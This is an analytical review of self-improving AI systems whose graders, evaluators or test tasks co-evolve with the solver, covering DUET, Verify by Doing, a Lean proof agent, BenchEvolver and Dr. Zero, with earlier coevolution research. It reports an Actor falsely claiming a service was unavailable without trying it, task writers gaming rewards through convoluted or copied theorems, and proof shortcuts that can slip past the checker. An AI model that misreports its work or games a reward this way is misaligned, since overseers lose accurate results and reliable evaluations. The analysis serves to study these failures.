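The grader's test has 78 pairs of answers in which the worse answer has more citations, so a grader that rewards citations without checking them will do badly. The grader scores each answer separately. For each pair, it gets full credit if it scores the better answer higher and half credit for a tie.

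All three design choices seem to help the grader, but the solver can improve even when the grader barely improves or gets worse. When tasks were taken in rotation, the grader ended up worse than it started, yet the solver still gained 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 under the full method. With deliberately bad starting instructions, the solver rose from 91.1% to 95.8%, while the grader rose only from 68.0% to 68.8%.

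A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also does not show the solver and grader improving together. On τ²-Bench, the solver improved from 83.3% to 89.6%, while the grader fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader improved from 45.0% to 55.0%, but the solver gained less than a percentage point.

The grader's quality may still matter, for two reasons. DUET saves the best solver and the best grader separately, so the grader in the table may not be the one that guided the solver. A grader can also write more useful critiques without getting better at ranking pairs.

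With Claude, the grader's largest gain was on GDPval, where agreement rose from 68.4% to 78.5%. That test has only 34 pairs, so the gain amounts to three or four pairs. Part of it may come from a fix to the output format. The evolved instructions include a warning that the software had failed to read some earlier verdicts and had recorded a default middling score for a workbook the grader had rated excellent. Reporting scores in a readable format would raise agreement with the reference even if the grader's judgment were no better. Gao and colleagues list the lack of any human check on the grading as a limitation.

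### Where labels enter DUET

DUET makes its edits without labels but uses labels to select which versions to keep. After each round, it scores both agents on a small labelled validation set and saves the best version of each. These sets range from 3 tasks for GDPval to 20 for SpreadsheetBench. DUET stops when neither agent has improved for ten rounds.

Gao and colleagues also ran a variant on GDPval without this step, keeping the final versions after 50 rounds. The solver scored 53.1%, against 52.2% with validation, and the grader's agreement was 74.0%, against 78.5%. Both agents still finished well above their starting scores, so DUET can work without labels on this benchmark. However, three validation tasks provide little evidence about which of several dozen versions is best, so removing them was unlikely to do much harm. The larger validation sets for the other benchmarks may be more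 useful, but Gao and colleagues report no such variant for those benchmarks.

### An evaluator that inspects the work

Verify by Doing works on a single task for three rounds, with two attempts in each. An agent called the Actor does the task, and an agent called the Evaluator grades the work. The Evaluator gathers its own evidence by opening files, running calculations and querying the applications the Actor used.

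*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) builds its tasks from real business workflows that span applications such as email, calendars and customer databases. A program checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places. One task was to follow up with people who had attended a webinar and update their customer records. The Actor claimed that the record service was unavailable, though it had never tried to use it, and the Evaluator accepted this claim. In the next round, a revised Actor updated the records. The Evaluator then queried the saved state from both attempts and found the new record only in the second.

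Other evidence favours judges that investigate. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 516 attempts at web searches, data tasks and office work, each labelled a success or a failure. They scored the judges on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Judges with access to the tools and the environment scored 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read the record. The judges with access still averaged only 0.72.

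The main example in *Verify by Doing* is a budget workbook for a tour. The Actor must assign each expense to whoever paid it, the tour manager or the production company, and get the totals and after-tax revenue right. The initial Evaluator looked for the expected labels and headers, so a workbook full of wrong numbers could pass. Generating more workbooks would not help if the Evaluator judged them all the same way.

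An editing agent therefore proposed a new Evaluator skill for reading the numbers in each payer's column, comparing them with the source files and checking that the columns add up. The revised Evaluator retrieved the expense and revenue cells, and the system adopted the skill. The selected workbook stayed the same, but the evidence for choosing it improved. Lin and colleagues later recalculated nine sums and seven net figures from those cells and found the arithmetic consistent.

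However, the arithmetic can be consistent even when an expense is listed under the wrong payer. If the production company paid a hotel bill of 4,000 but the bill is in the tour manager's column, the combined total is still correct. Finding the mistake requires checking the source records.

### Separate tests for the Evaluator and the Actor

The first round only collects two attempts and chooses between them. In each later round, the current Actor and a proposed new one both attempt the task. The system then makes three decisions:

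1. **Which Evaluator to keep.** The current and proposed Evaluators inspect the same attempts and write reports. A reviewer with fixed instructions picks the report with better support in the evidence. It compares them twice, with the order swapped, and the new Evaluator takes over only if it wins both times.
2. **Which output to keep.** A selector, also with fixed instructions, uses the chosen Evaluator's findings to pick the best eligible output so far, including those from earlier rounds.
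3. **Which Actor to keep.** The new Actor takes over only if the selector picks its own fresh output and clearly prefers it in two separate comparisons, each in both orders.

Swapping the order protects against a reviewer that tends to favour whichever report comes first, since its two choices would cancel out. It protects less against random choices. A reviewer that chose between the two reports by coin toss would adopt a useless Evaluator one time in four. A new Actor has to win four comparisons, so it would pass by coin toss only one time in sixteen.

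Because the output and the Actor are chosen separately, a better Evaluator can help even when the new attempts fail. In one customer-support task, both attempts in the last round failed, but a revised Evaluator detected a flaw in the selected output and switched to a successful one from the round before.

The Actor test is strict but imperfect. On AutomationBench, Lin and colleagues compared each proposed Actor's output with the competing output, using official scores that the system never saw. Among the cases where the scores differed, the system had rejected 374 of the 419 Actors that did worse. The other 45 made up about 22% of the 201 Actors it accepted.

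### Verify by Doing's results

In the main experiments, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, played every role. The banking benchmark has 97 tasks in which an agent serves a customer according to bank policy. These are the shares of tasks passed, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% ± 1.6 | 35.1% ± 3.1 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% ± 2.1 | 40.5% ± 2.6 |
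| Adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine | 33.7% ± 2.2 | 41.2% ± 1.0 |
| Verify by Doing without active inspection | 34.3% ± 1.6 | 46.0% ± 1.6 |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed Evaluator | 35.4% ± 1.8 | 47.1% ± 2.6 |
| Full Verify by Doing | 37.0% ± 1.9 | 49.5% ± 2.1 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine search with benchmark scores | 42.6% ± 0.9 | 56.4% ± 1.6 |

Much of the gain over a single attempt comes from making six attempts and choosing well among them. On AutomationBench, this accounts for 8.9 of the 14.7 points gained.

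Revising the Evaluator adds 1.6 points there, while repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the effect could easily be due to chance. The effect is 2.4 points on banking and 1.3 on a set of 133 GDPval tasks, each again close to its standard error. All three effects are positive, but that would happen one time in eight even if revising the Evaluator made no difference. Active inspection has larger effects of 2.7, 3.5 and 1.9 points. Lin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a Qwen model, and Verify by Doing again did best, but they did not repeat these ablations.

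Better evidence that the Evaluator itself improved comes from a test in which Lin and colleagues gave different Evaluators the same six outputs for each AutomationBench task and let them choose one. The initial Evaluator's choices passed 31.2% of the time, and the revised Evaluators' choices passed 35.8%. In one task, two outputs recorded the same invoices and updates, but the final message in one broke an instruction to list only completed actions. The initial Evaluator treated them as equal, while the revised one checked the message and chose correctly. The 4.6-point gain is larger than the 1.6-point gain in the full system, perhaps because an improving Actor already avoids some errors that a better Evaluator would catch.

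The bottom row shows how much real scores help, though the comparison favors that method because it used the benchmark's scores both to guide its changes and to choose its final outputs. The same search without those scores reached 31.8% on AutomationBench and 41.2% on banking. Verify by Doing closes about half of the gap between the search with scores and the search without them on each.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine without its anchor

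Iacob and colleagues' method chooses evaluators by their record on trusted labels. Lin and colleagues had to remove this part because their setting allows no labels. In their adaptation, a fixed model procedure reads each evaluator's report on an output and decides whether the report's findings follow from the evidence and the task. A well-supported report counts as a success and a faulty one as a failure. The original formula then turns this record into a cautious estimate.

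That formula suits long records, but here an evaluator can have at most six results, one for each attempt. An incumbent with four reports, all good, scores 0.55. To beat it, a challenger would need five reports, all good, which would score 0.61. Replacements should therefore be rare, however good the challengers are. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that six attempts may reduce the search tree to little more than a single sequence of changes.

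The 33.7% was therefore achieved without the method's anchor and with a very small search budget, so it is not a fair measure of the original, which had 12,288 evaluations. On banking, the adapted version scored no higher than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which kept its evaluator fixed. Another method, which also keeps its evaluator fixed and revises the Actor's instructions using past comparisons, reached 45.4%.

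### What replaces the anchor

During training, DUET relies on the update agent's judgment instead of an anchor. It adopts any revised grader that stays within the edit limit, without requiring it to beat the old one, so the grading standard can shift without an outside check. For example, the evolved grader for financial questions gives 7 or 8 out of 10 to some answers with an important figure it can't confirm, provided they cite the right company filing, admit that the figure is unverified and are otherwise sound. This may be sensible, since many filings fail to load, but only a trusted label could show whether it is too generous. The validation set provides such a check afterwards. Without it, the last check on the graders is a Claude model that follows fixed instructions.

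Verify by Doing tests a new Evaluator before adopting it, but against the reviewer's opinion instead of labels. An anchor shows how often an evaluator is right, while the reviewer can only assess which of two reports has better support. For a new task with no known answer, the reviewer's opinion may be the only check available.

Verify by Doing ultimately relies on two fixed things, the reviewer's instructions and the recorded state of the files and applications. The recorded state is more reliable because a spreadsheet cell contains a certain number regardless of any model's judgment. But a model still has to interpret that number, and the same model serves as Actor, Evaluator and reviewer. Lin and colleagues warn that the three may share errors.

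One such error occurred in a task about overdue invoices. After two rounds, the system had selected a correct report. In the third, the Evaluator wrongly used the time a file was saved as the report's business date. With that date, all six invoices fell into the oldest overdue category, so the system replaced the correct report with a wrong one.

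## Making the tests harder while the checker stays fixed

When an exact checker exists, the evaluation doesn't depend on a model reading a date correctly. The standard can stay fixed while the tasks change, as when the researchers changed the robot's obstacles by hand. A self-improving agent from July 2026 applies this idea to formal mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, and the theorems get harder as it improves. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stays the same, so the search edits only the software around it, including the prompts, the tools and the procedure for repairing a failed proof.

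### What Lean checks

People who write Lean proofs mostly use tactics, which are commands that fill in steps automatically. Lean expands the result into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else. A faulty tactic, or a faulty tool that an agent makes for itself, may therefore fail to produce a proof, but it can't get a false one accepted.

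The agent can rewrite nearly all of its own code, but not the program that runs it. That program submits each finished proof to Lean and counts a success only if Lean accepts it. The agent has no access to the scoring, so it gains nothing by reporting that it has proved a theorem. The program also stops the agent's code from starting other programs. One version of the agent crashed on almost every task because its new search tool tried to start one.

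Some risk of a false proof remains. Lean has a setting that skips the kernel's check, so its manual treats honest proof attempts differently from possibly malicious ones. Comparator, a tool on the package site Reservoir, guards against such bypasses by confirming that a submission proves the original statement from permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. Several of the evolved agents also used native_decide, a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) warn that it can be used to prove false statements, and Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, doesn't allow it. A success in this experiment is therefore very probably a real proof, but it is slightly less certain than a proof that relies on the kernel alone.

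### Replacing tasks that every agent solves

The agents face 76 tasks at a time. The initial set had 27 warm-up lemmas, 46 problems from miniF2F (competition problems stated in Lean) and 3 from PutnamBench, a much harder set from an undergraduate competition. The first agent, or seed, solved 28 of the 76. Replacement tasks come from a pool of 365, most of them Putnam problems.

Each generation adds up to three agents, and the tasks stay fixed until it ends. The update then works like this:

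1. If the generation's best agent solved less than 30% of the tasks, nothing changes.
2. Otherwise, the system retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved, starting with the easiest level.
3. If the best agent has mastered at least 70% of the retired task's level, the replacement comes from the next level up. If not, it comes from the same level.
4. Among the candidates, the system prefers areas of mathematics in which agents have failed most often.

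The system rechecks the 70% threshold after every swap, which slows the rise in difficulty. For example, suppose the best agent solves 20 of the 27 warm-up lemmas, or 74%, and the system retires six of those 20. After four swaps, the agent has solved 16 of the remaining 23, just under 70%. The first four replacements are therefore miniF2F problems, and the last two are new warm-up lemmas.

Each generation adds at most three new agents, so "every agent" is an easy condition to meet. Once a task is removed, a later agent can also lose the ability to solve it without scoring lower.

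### One agent as the yardstick

An agent that solves 32% of a hard set may be better than one that solved 40% of an easy set. To compare them, the system re-runs the best agent on the new tasks and updates a difficulty coefficient,

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{\max(r_{t+1},\, 0.1)}, \qquad c_0 = 1,$$

where $r_t$ is that agent's solve rate on the old tasks and $r_{t+1}$ its rate on the new ones. The 0.1 prevents a near-zero score from producing an enormous coefficient. Every agent's adjusted score is its solve rate times the coefficient in force when it was tested.

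If the best agent's score drops from 0.40 to 0.32 on the harder tasks, the coefficient becomes 0.40/0.32 = 1.25, which keeps the agent's adjusted score at 0.40. A new agent that solves 36% of the harder tasks gets an adjusted score of 0.36 × 1.25 = 0.45 and ranks above it.

This requires much less retesting than the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which deletes old scores and tests agents again to replace them, because only one agent has to repeat the tasks. But it applies the same conversion rate to all agents, which has the same drawback as converting a lenient judge's scores to a strict judge's standard.

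The rate is also uncertain. With 76 tasks, the standard error of each solve rate is about 5.5 percentage points. If the old and new sets were independent samples, a measured ratio of 1.25 would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.9. The real error should be smaller because at least 70 of the tasks stay the same, but a difference of a few tasks can still change the scores noticeably. After generation 9, the coefficient rose from 2.07 to 2.47. The best agent had solved 25 tasks on the old set, so this rise means it solved 21 on the new one. That four-task difference raised all later adjusted scores by 19%.

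These errors compound each time the coefficient rises, which happened 11 times during the run, taking it from 1.00 to 3.17. If chance typically shifts each re-run by two tasks out of 25, the error is about 8% per step and roughly a quarter after 11 steps, even if upward and downward shifts are equally likely.

They are also more likely to push the coefficient up than down. The system picks the agent with the highest score, and part of a high score is usually luck that won't repeat. Take three equally good agents that each solve 26 tasks on average, give or take two. The best of the three will score about 27.7 on average, but will average 26 when re-run on tasks of the same difficulty. The coefficient rises by 6.5%, and eleven such rises would double it without the tasks getting any harder. The developers report that the language model's output varied between runs on borderline problems, but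 not by how much.

A sturdier method uses many overlapping results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting 1,324 scores to

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1. One lucky result has little influence on such a fit. The curve also shows why a single multiplier is too simple. If the new tasks lower one agent from 40% to 32%, and the slope is the same for both sets, an agent at 90% should drop only to about 86%. Multiplying by 1.25 would give it an impossible 108%.

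Even with this much data, Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. The Lean system could reduce its error by re-running several agents after each change, including some it had not picked for their high scores.

### The held-out results

The developers tested selected agents on 244 held-out miniF2F problems. Multiplying each agent's solve rate by its coefficient gives the adjusted scores below:

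| Agent | Current tasks solved | Coefficient | Adjusted score | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.8% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| Best of generation 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| Best of generation 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| Best of generation 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| Best of generation 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The final agent solved more than three times as many held-out problems as the seed. But the adjusted score was badly wrong at generation 9, where it rated an agent that solved fewer held-out problems than the seed almost the same as the best agent of generation 2. The adjusted score also affects which agents become parents, so such an error can misdirect the search. The search recovered in this run, probably because the archive still contained better agents.

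A second run kept the original 76 tasks for all 15 generations. Its two highest-scoring agents solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the held-out problems, so the run with changing tasks led by 13 points. That gap has a standard error of about four points, so the choice of test problems alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, the developers tested nine agents from the run with changing tasks and only two from the other. If the scores of nine equally good agents had independent errors of three points each, the highest score would be about 4.5 points too high on average, compared with 1.7 for the higher of two. The agent that reached 45.1% also had the highest adjusted score of those listed, though, so the developers could have chosen it without seeing the held-out results.

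The timing of the gains is a bigger problem for the comparison. The run with changing tasks had reached 38.9% by generation 2, when at most 12 of the 76 tasks had been replaced. More than half of its final lead came before the tasks had changed much, which suggests that a good edit turned up early by luck. With one run of each kind, there is no way to tell how often that would happen. A useful third condition would replace tasks at the same rate with others of equal difficulty, to separate the benefit of harder tasks from the benefit of new ones.

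Most of the useful edits were modest. Successful agents wrote a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again, using tools to catch theorem names that the model had invented. More retries did not always help, and an agent allowed 20 to 25 attempts solved only 3 of 76 tasks. Agents often considered breaking a theorem into lemmas and proving each separately, but versions that did this tended to fail when assembling the pieces. A partly assembled proof received no reward because the reward depended entirely on Lean's verdict. The result is still far below that of the best hand-designed system, Goedel-Architect, which solves 99.2% of the same test set with a different language model.

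### When a model writes the theorems

A pool of 365 tasks eventually runs out, but a model can write new theorems indefinitely. Lean can check the proofs of these theorems, but not whether they were worth proving.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained one model (the solver) to prove 3,323 theorems and another (the writer) to write easier theorems related to the ones still unproved. If a share $s$ of the solver's attempts at a new theorem succeed, the writer's reward is $1 - s$, so harder theorems bring a higher reward. But the reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or proves it too easily.

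With this reward alone, the writer learned to produce needlessly complicated theorems. Over 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These theorems were hard and provable, as the reward required, but they didn't help the solver much with the theorems it was meant to learn.

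The remedy was a third model that scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The projected share of theorems the solver would eventually prove was 67.1% with this model and 65.5% without it. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so this 1.6-point difference is only just large enough to take seriously. Keeping the writer frozen worked less well than either version, because the solver soon mastered everything the writer produced. Even with an exact proof checker, the system still needed a language model to judge the tasks. That judge stayed frozen, and the researchers had tuned its instructions by reading the theorems from a long trial run.

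*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the judge with a calculation. Its reward compares how training on a new task would change the solver's weights with how training on a trusted reference task would change them:

$$r(\tilde x) = \cos\big(g(\tilde x),\, g_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $g(\tilde x)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the gradients for the new task and the reference, and the cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. On coding tasks, this reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than a reward for difficulty did, and this difference was much larger than the variation between three runs.

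In Lean, the writer could see the theorem behind the reference, and copying that theorem was the easiest way to match its gradient. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Lean correctly accepted their proofs. The researchers reduced the copying by lowering the reward for theorems worded like the original.

### Building a harder task from its solution

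Lean can check a proof of a new theorem, but a new programming task needs its own tests, and a model can make mistakes when writing them. *BenchEvolver* (2026) starts from a task that current models already solve. A model first rewrites the task's reference program so that the old method no longer works, then writes a problem statement and test inputs to match. The expected outputs come from running the new program.

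In one original task, the solver counts the ways to shift a list of numbers so that each stays within its own limits. Each limit allows an unbroken range of shifts, so the solver finds where the ranges overlap. The harder version replaces addition with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. If $x + 1$ must lie between 2 and 4, $x$ can be 1, 2 or 3. If $x \oplus 1$ must lie between 2 and 4, $x$ can be 2, 3 or 5. The allowed values now have gaps, so the program needs a different algorithm.

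A wrong reference program would produce wrong tests, so the system compares three sources on the public examples:

- the reference program;
- a simple, slow program that a model writes from the problem statement alone;
- a model's own answers, also from the statement alone.

If they disagree, the system tries to find and repair the faulty part, and it rejects the task after three failed repairs. It also runs the slow program on the hidden tests that are small enough. Scientific coding tasks rarely allow a brute-force solution, so for these a model gets three tries at solving the task from the statement, and its best attempt must pass at least half the tests. This much weaker check can reveal a vague statement, but it may miss a wrong formula if the model makes the same mistake both times.

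The system then gives valid tasks to a panel of models and keeps those that are harder than the original. On tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming, 97.7% of the accepted tasks were valid with GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, compared with 79.3% when the same model wrote the statement first. Another language model judged validity, so neither figure is reliable to a tenth of a percentage point.

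The Qwen Team found that tasks models never solve are more likely to be faulty, so even a few faulty tasks matter. For example, if 5 of 100 candidate tasks are faulty, and the panel solves none of the faulty ones and finds 30 of the sound ones hard enough, faulty tasks make up 14% of those accepted. For LiveCodeBench-Plus, the public benchmark built this way, human reviewers therefore checked every new task, and the researchers dropped those with a combined pass rate below 5%.

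The new tasks are harder than the hard originals they replaced, with the average pass rate across eight models falling from 87.0% to 45.7%. GPT-5.5, which was not on the panel that selected the tasks, fell from 97.1% to 62.3%, so the added difficulty is not limited to the panel's particular weaknesses. The final benchmark has 91 problems, on which the models score between 27.5% and 62.6%. It distinguishes the weakest models from the strongest, but the top two are only 3.5 points apart, too close to rank with confidence.

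### Training on the harder tasks

The same method can supply training material. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, write harder versions of tasks that it had solved five times out of five. From a pool of 880 original tasks, this produced 586 new ones. They then trained copies of the same model on the old tasks, the new ones or both. The table shows average pass rates over two runs:

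| Training tasks | LiveCodeBench, hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy (96) | Evolved by another model (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| Original | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| New | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

Training on the new tasks alone gave better results on all three tests than training on the originals, although there were fewer new tasks. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the tasks in the last column, so the gain there can't come only from learning how gpt-oss-20b writes tasks.

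Most of the differences are small, however. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, adding the new tasks to the originals raised the score by 3.6 points, or about three problems out of 80. The abstract's "70.7%" refers to this gap, since a gain of 8.7 points is 70.7% larger than one of 5.1. All the scores are also somewhat too high, because for each row and test the researchers reported the point in training where the average of the two runs was highest on that test. Using a separate validation set to choose the stopping point would have avoided this.

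The experiment also covers only one round. The improved model did not write the next set of tasks, so it is not yet known whether the gains would continue or the tasks would degenerate as the theorems did.

### Harder at what?

Competitive-programming experts who reviewed BenchEvolver's new tasks also counted 30 kinds of algorithm in them, compared with 19 in the originals. The wider range is good for training, but a model may score lower on the new tasks because it lacks a specialised technique, not because it is worse at the skills the original benchmark covered.

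*Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes harder versions of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. An agent starts from a solved task, explores further, records every step and writes a new question that those steps answer. For example, a question about Taylor Swift's first album becomes one about the debut album of an actor in one of her music videos. A second agent repeats the steps to confirm that they give the same result. This check is stronger than a judge's opinion of the answer, though it doesn't rule out other correct answers. Some tasks changed from looking up facts to mathematics and coding, and Guo, Zhou and colleagues count such shifts as a strength.

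*Make Benchmarks Live Again* takes the opposite approach, keeping each new task within the original benchmark's list of skills. It looks for weaknesses that models already show on those skills, including shortcuts they use to reach correct answers, and writes new questions that target them. Its versions of a mathematics competition and a coding benchmark separated weak, medium and strong models more clearly than the originals did.

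The choice of models that steer the process also affects what a harder test measures. In *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly rewrites the program that generates the tasks. It aims for tasks with low average scores and a wide gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 58.6% to 29.3%, while Claude's went from 83.5% to 83.9%. The tasks also became harder for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had no part in the process and fell from 73.6% to 39.6%. But aiming for a wide gap also rewards tasks that suit one of the two models, and here the favoured model, Claude, had written the tasks.

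## How co-evolving pairs fail: from early simulations to search agents

Changing tests along with the programs they test is an old idea in evolutionary computing, in which a computer develops solutions by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting them. By about 2001, researchers in that field had worked out how these pairs of tests and programs tend to fail.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

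In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks for lists of 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer steps are better. Between 1962 and 1969, mathematicians had reduced the best known network from 65 steps to 60.

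At first, each network's score was the share of randomly chosen lists that it sorted correctly. After a few generations, nearly every network sorted most of the lists, so few of the tests still separated better networks from worse ones. The population also got stuck on networks that no small change could improve. The best network from these runs had 65 steps.

Hillis then added a second population, the parasites, each a group of 10 to 20 lists. A parasite scored a point for every list that a neighbouring network failed to sort. When a flawed network spread through the population, lists that exposed its flaw soon spread too. The best network from these runs had 61 steps, one more than the record.

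These are the best results from each kind of run, not averages, and some runs with parasites lasted much longer. But the runs without parasites tended to get stuck within a few hundred generations, so extra time would probably not have made up the difference. Hillis also gave both kinds a head start by building the initial networks with the 32 opening steps that most of the best known networks share.

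The result was easy to check because sorting has an absolute standard. A network that sorts all $2^{16}$ = 65,536 lists of sixteen 0s and 1s can sort any list of sixteen numbers. Many co-evolving pairs have no outside test like this.

### Measuring progress when both sides change

Suppose simulated predators catch simulated prey half the time in generation 10 and still catch them half the time in generation 500. Both sides may have improved a lot, or neither may have changed. If these contests follow the Bradley–Terry model, which J-Zero applies to pairs of answers, the catch rate depends only on the difference in skill. A rise from 50% to 73% then means the difference grew by 1, but the predators may have improved by 1 or the prey may have got worse by 1.

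Cliff and Miller's 1995 remedy was to save the best individual from every generation and, after the run, test each one against opponents from earlier generations. Results against the same opponent are comparable. If the predator from generation 500 catches the prey from generation 10 more often than the predator from generation 10 did, predators have become better at catching those prey.

In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon studied creatures that competed to control a cube. Testing the champions from all 500 generations on each side against each other would have taken 250,000 contests, so they used every tenth generation, which cut the number to 2,500. The resulting tables showed that some later champions lost to opponents that their own ancestors had beaten, which the scores recorded during the run could not have revealed.

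### Disengagement

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) reduced co-evolution to games between numbers. In the simplest version, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Selection uses only wins and losses, but the researchers can see each player's true quality.

Noble's lecture notes, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe two co-evolving populations of 25 players each. When each player met 15 opponents from the other population, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each player met only one, the populations repeatedly disengaged: one side got so far ahead that every contest had the same result.

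If one population has numbers between 60 and 70 and the other has numbers between 20 and 30, every player in the weaker population loses every contest. A 30 gets the same score as a 20, so selection can't favour it. The stronger population has the same problem, since a 60 wins as often as a 70. Both populations drift at random until they overlap again.

Disengagement is less likely when each player meets more opponents. Suppose 10% of opponents would lose to a good player but beat a slightly worse one. A single contest has a 10% chance of separating the two players, while 15 contests have a 79% chance. More contests don't help once no such opponents are left.

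The remedy in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) is to make the parasites less harsh, like a virus that spreads better if it doesn't kill its host. A test that every program fails no longer gets the highest score. The method helped in a simple model, and results on sorting networks suggested it could help with practical problems too. Noble compares the ideal test to a teacher's questions, which should distinguish between students instead of defeating them all. J-Zero's filter follows the same principle by keeping the tasks on which the Solver's scores vary most.

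Disengagement can also come from recording only wins and losses. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon had two creatures from the same population face the same opponent and compared how well each did. Even if both lose, one usually loses by less, and selection can favour it.

### Cycling

Rock-paper-scissors shows how each side can keep beating the other without getting any better. In this example, the two sides take turns switching to whatever beats the other's current move:

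| Who switches | Side A | Side B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Rock | Scissors | A |
| B | Rock | Paper | B |
| A | Scissors | Paper | A |
| B | Scissors | Rock | B |
| A | Paper | Rock | A |
| B | Paper | Scissors | B |
| A | Rock | Scissors | A |

After six switches, both sides are back where they started. Every switch turned a guaranteed loss into a guaranteed win, so a chart of each side's gains would look like steady improvement.

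Rock, paper and scissors are equally good, so this cycle does no harm. In another of Watson and Pollack's games, quality can fall. Each player has several numbers, and a contest depends only on the one in which the two players are closest. Here are three players with two numbers each:

| Player | Numbers | Total | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 and 70 | 80 | Y, by 70 to 60 |
| Y | 50 and 60 | 110 | Z, by 60 to 40 |
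| Z | 25 and 40 | 65 | X, by 25 to 10 |

Y has the highest total and is better than Z on both numbers. But X can take over a population of Ys, and Z can then replace X. Each newcomer beats the player it replaces, yet the total falls from 110 to 80 and then to 65. Noble points out that this effect lowered true quality in the full game, and that random drift does not explain the fall.

A different problem arises when the number in which the players differ most decides each contest. Players specialise in a few numbers at a time and neglect the rest, so no good all-rounders evolve.

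Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that cycling, in which populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies, was the most common outcome of competitive co-evolution experiments up to then. They found no evidence in those experiments of long-term progress against opponents in general.

### Testing against past opponents

Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, proposed a "hall of fame", which keeps good individuals from earlier generations as opponents for later ones. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. In rock-paper-scissors, a hall of fame stops the players from cycling through the moves. Once it contains all three moves, every move wins once, draws once and loses once against it, so switching no longer raises the score.

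However, the newest opponents matter less as the archive grows. After 100 generations with one champion each, a random sample of ten opponents has a 10% chance of including the latest champion. The test becomes nearly fixed, and players adapt to the history of one run.

Miconi and Channon describe a predator-and-prey experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which individuals that evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some conditions lost to individuals that had evolved without one. Beating opponents from one's own history therefore doesn't guarantee beating unfamiliar ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses an anchor with outside labels for its evaluators, so their standing doesn't depend only on opponents from the same run.

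An archive also needs reliable results. The rules of rock-paper-scissors determine who won, but if one model writes both the questions and the answers used to grade another model, an archive of old questions will keep the wrong answers along with the right ones.

### A proposer and a solver that agree on wrong answers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, found a failure of this kind in Dr. Zero, a method for training agents that answer questions by searching for information. (They are not the group behind MetaBench-Harness.) Dr. Zero trains two models together:

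1. The proposer reads a source document and writes a question and an answer, which becomes the label.
2. The solver searches for the answer and responds five times.
3. Training rewards the solver for responses that match the label.
4. If $k$ of the five responses match, the proposer's reward is

$$f(k) = \frac{5-k}{4} \quad \text{for } 0 < k < 5,$$

and 0 if none or all of them match.

The reward of zero for $k = 0$ is meant to discourage impossible questions, much like the milder scoring of parasites. The highest reward goes to questions that the solver gets right only once in five attempts, which are at the frontier of its ability.

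But the formula counts how often the solver matches the label, even when the label is wrong. Suppose a document says that work on a bridge began in 1924 and that the bridge opened in 1932. The proposer confuses the dates and asks when the bridge opened, with 1924 as the label. If the solver never answers 1924, the proposer gets no reward. But training on that label may teach the solver to give the wrong date. If the solver then answers 1924 once in five attempts on a later question with the same wrong label, the proposer gets the full reward of 1.00, as if the question were just the right difficulty. A correctly labeled question that the solver matches three times in five earns only 0.50.

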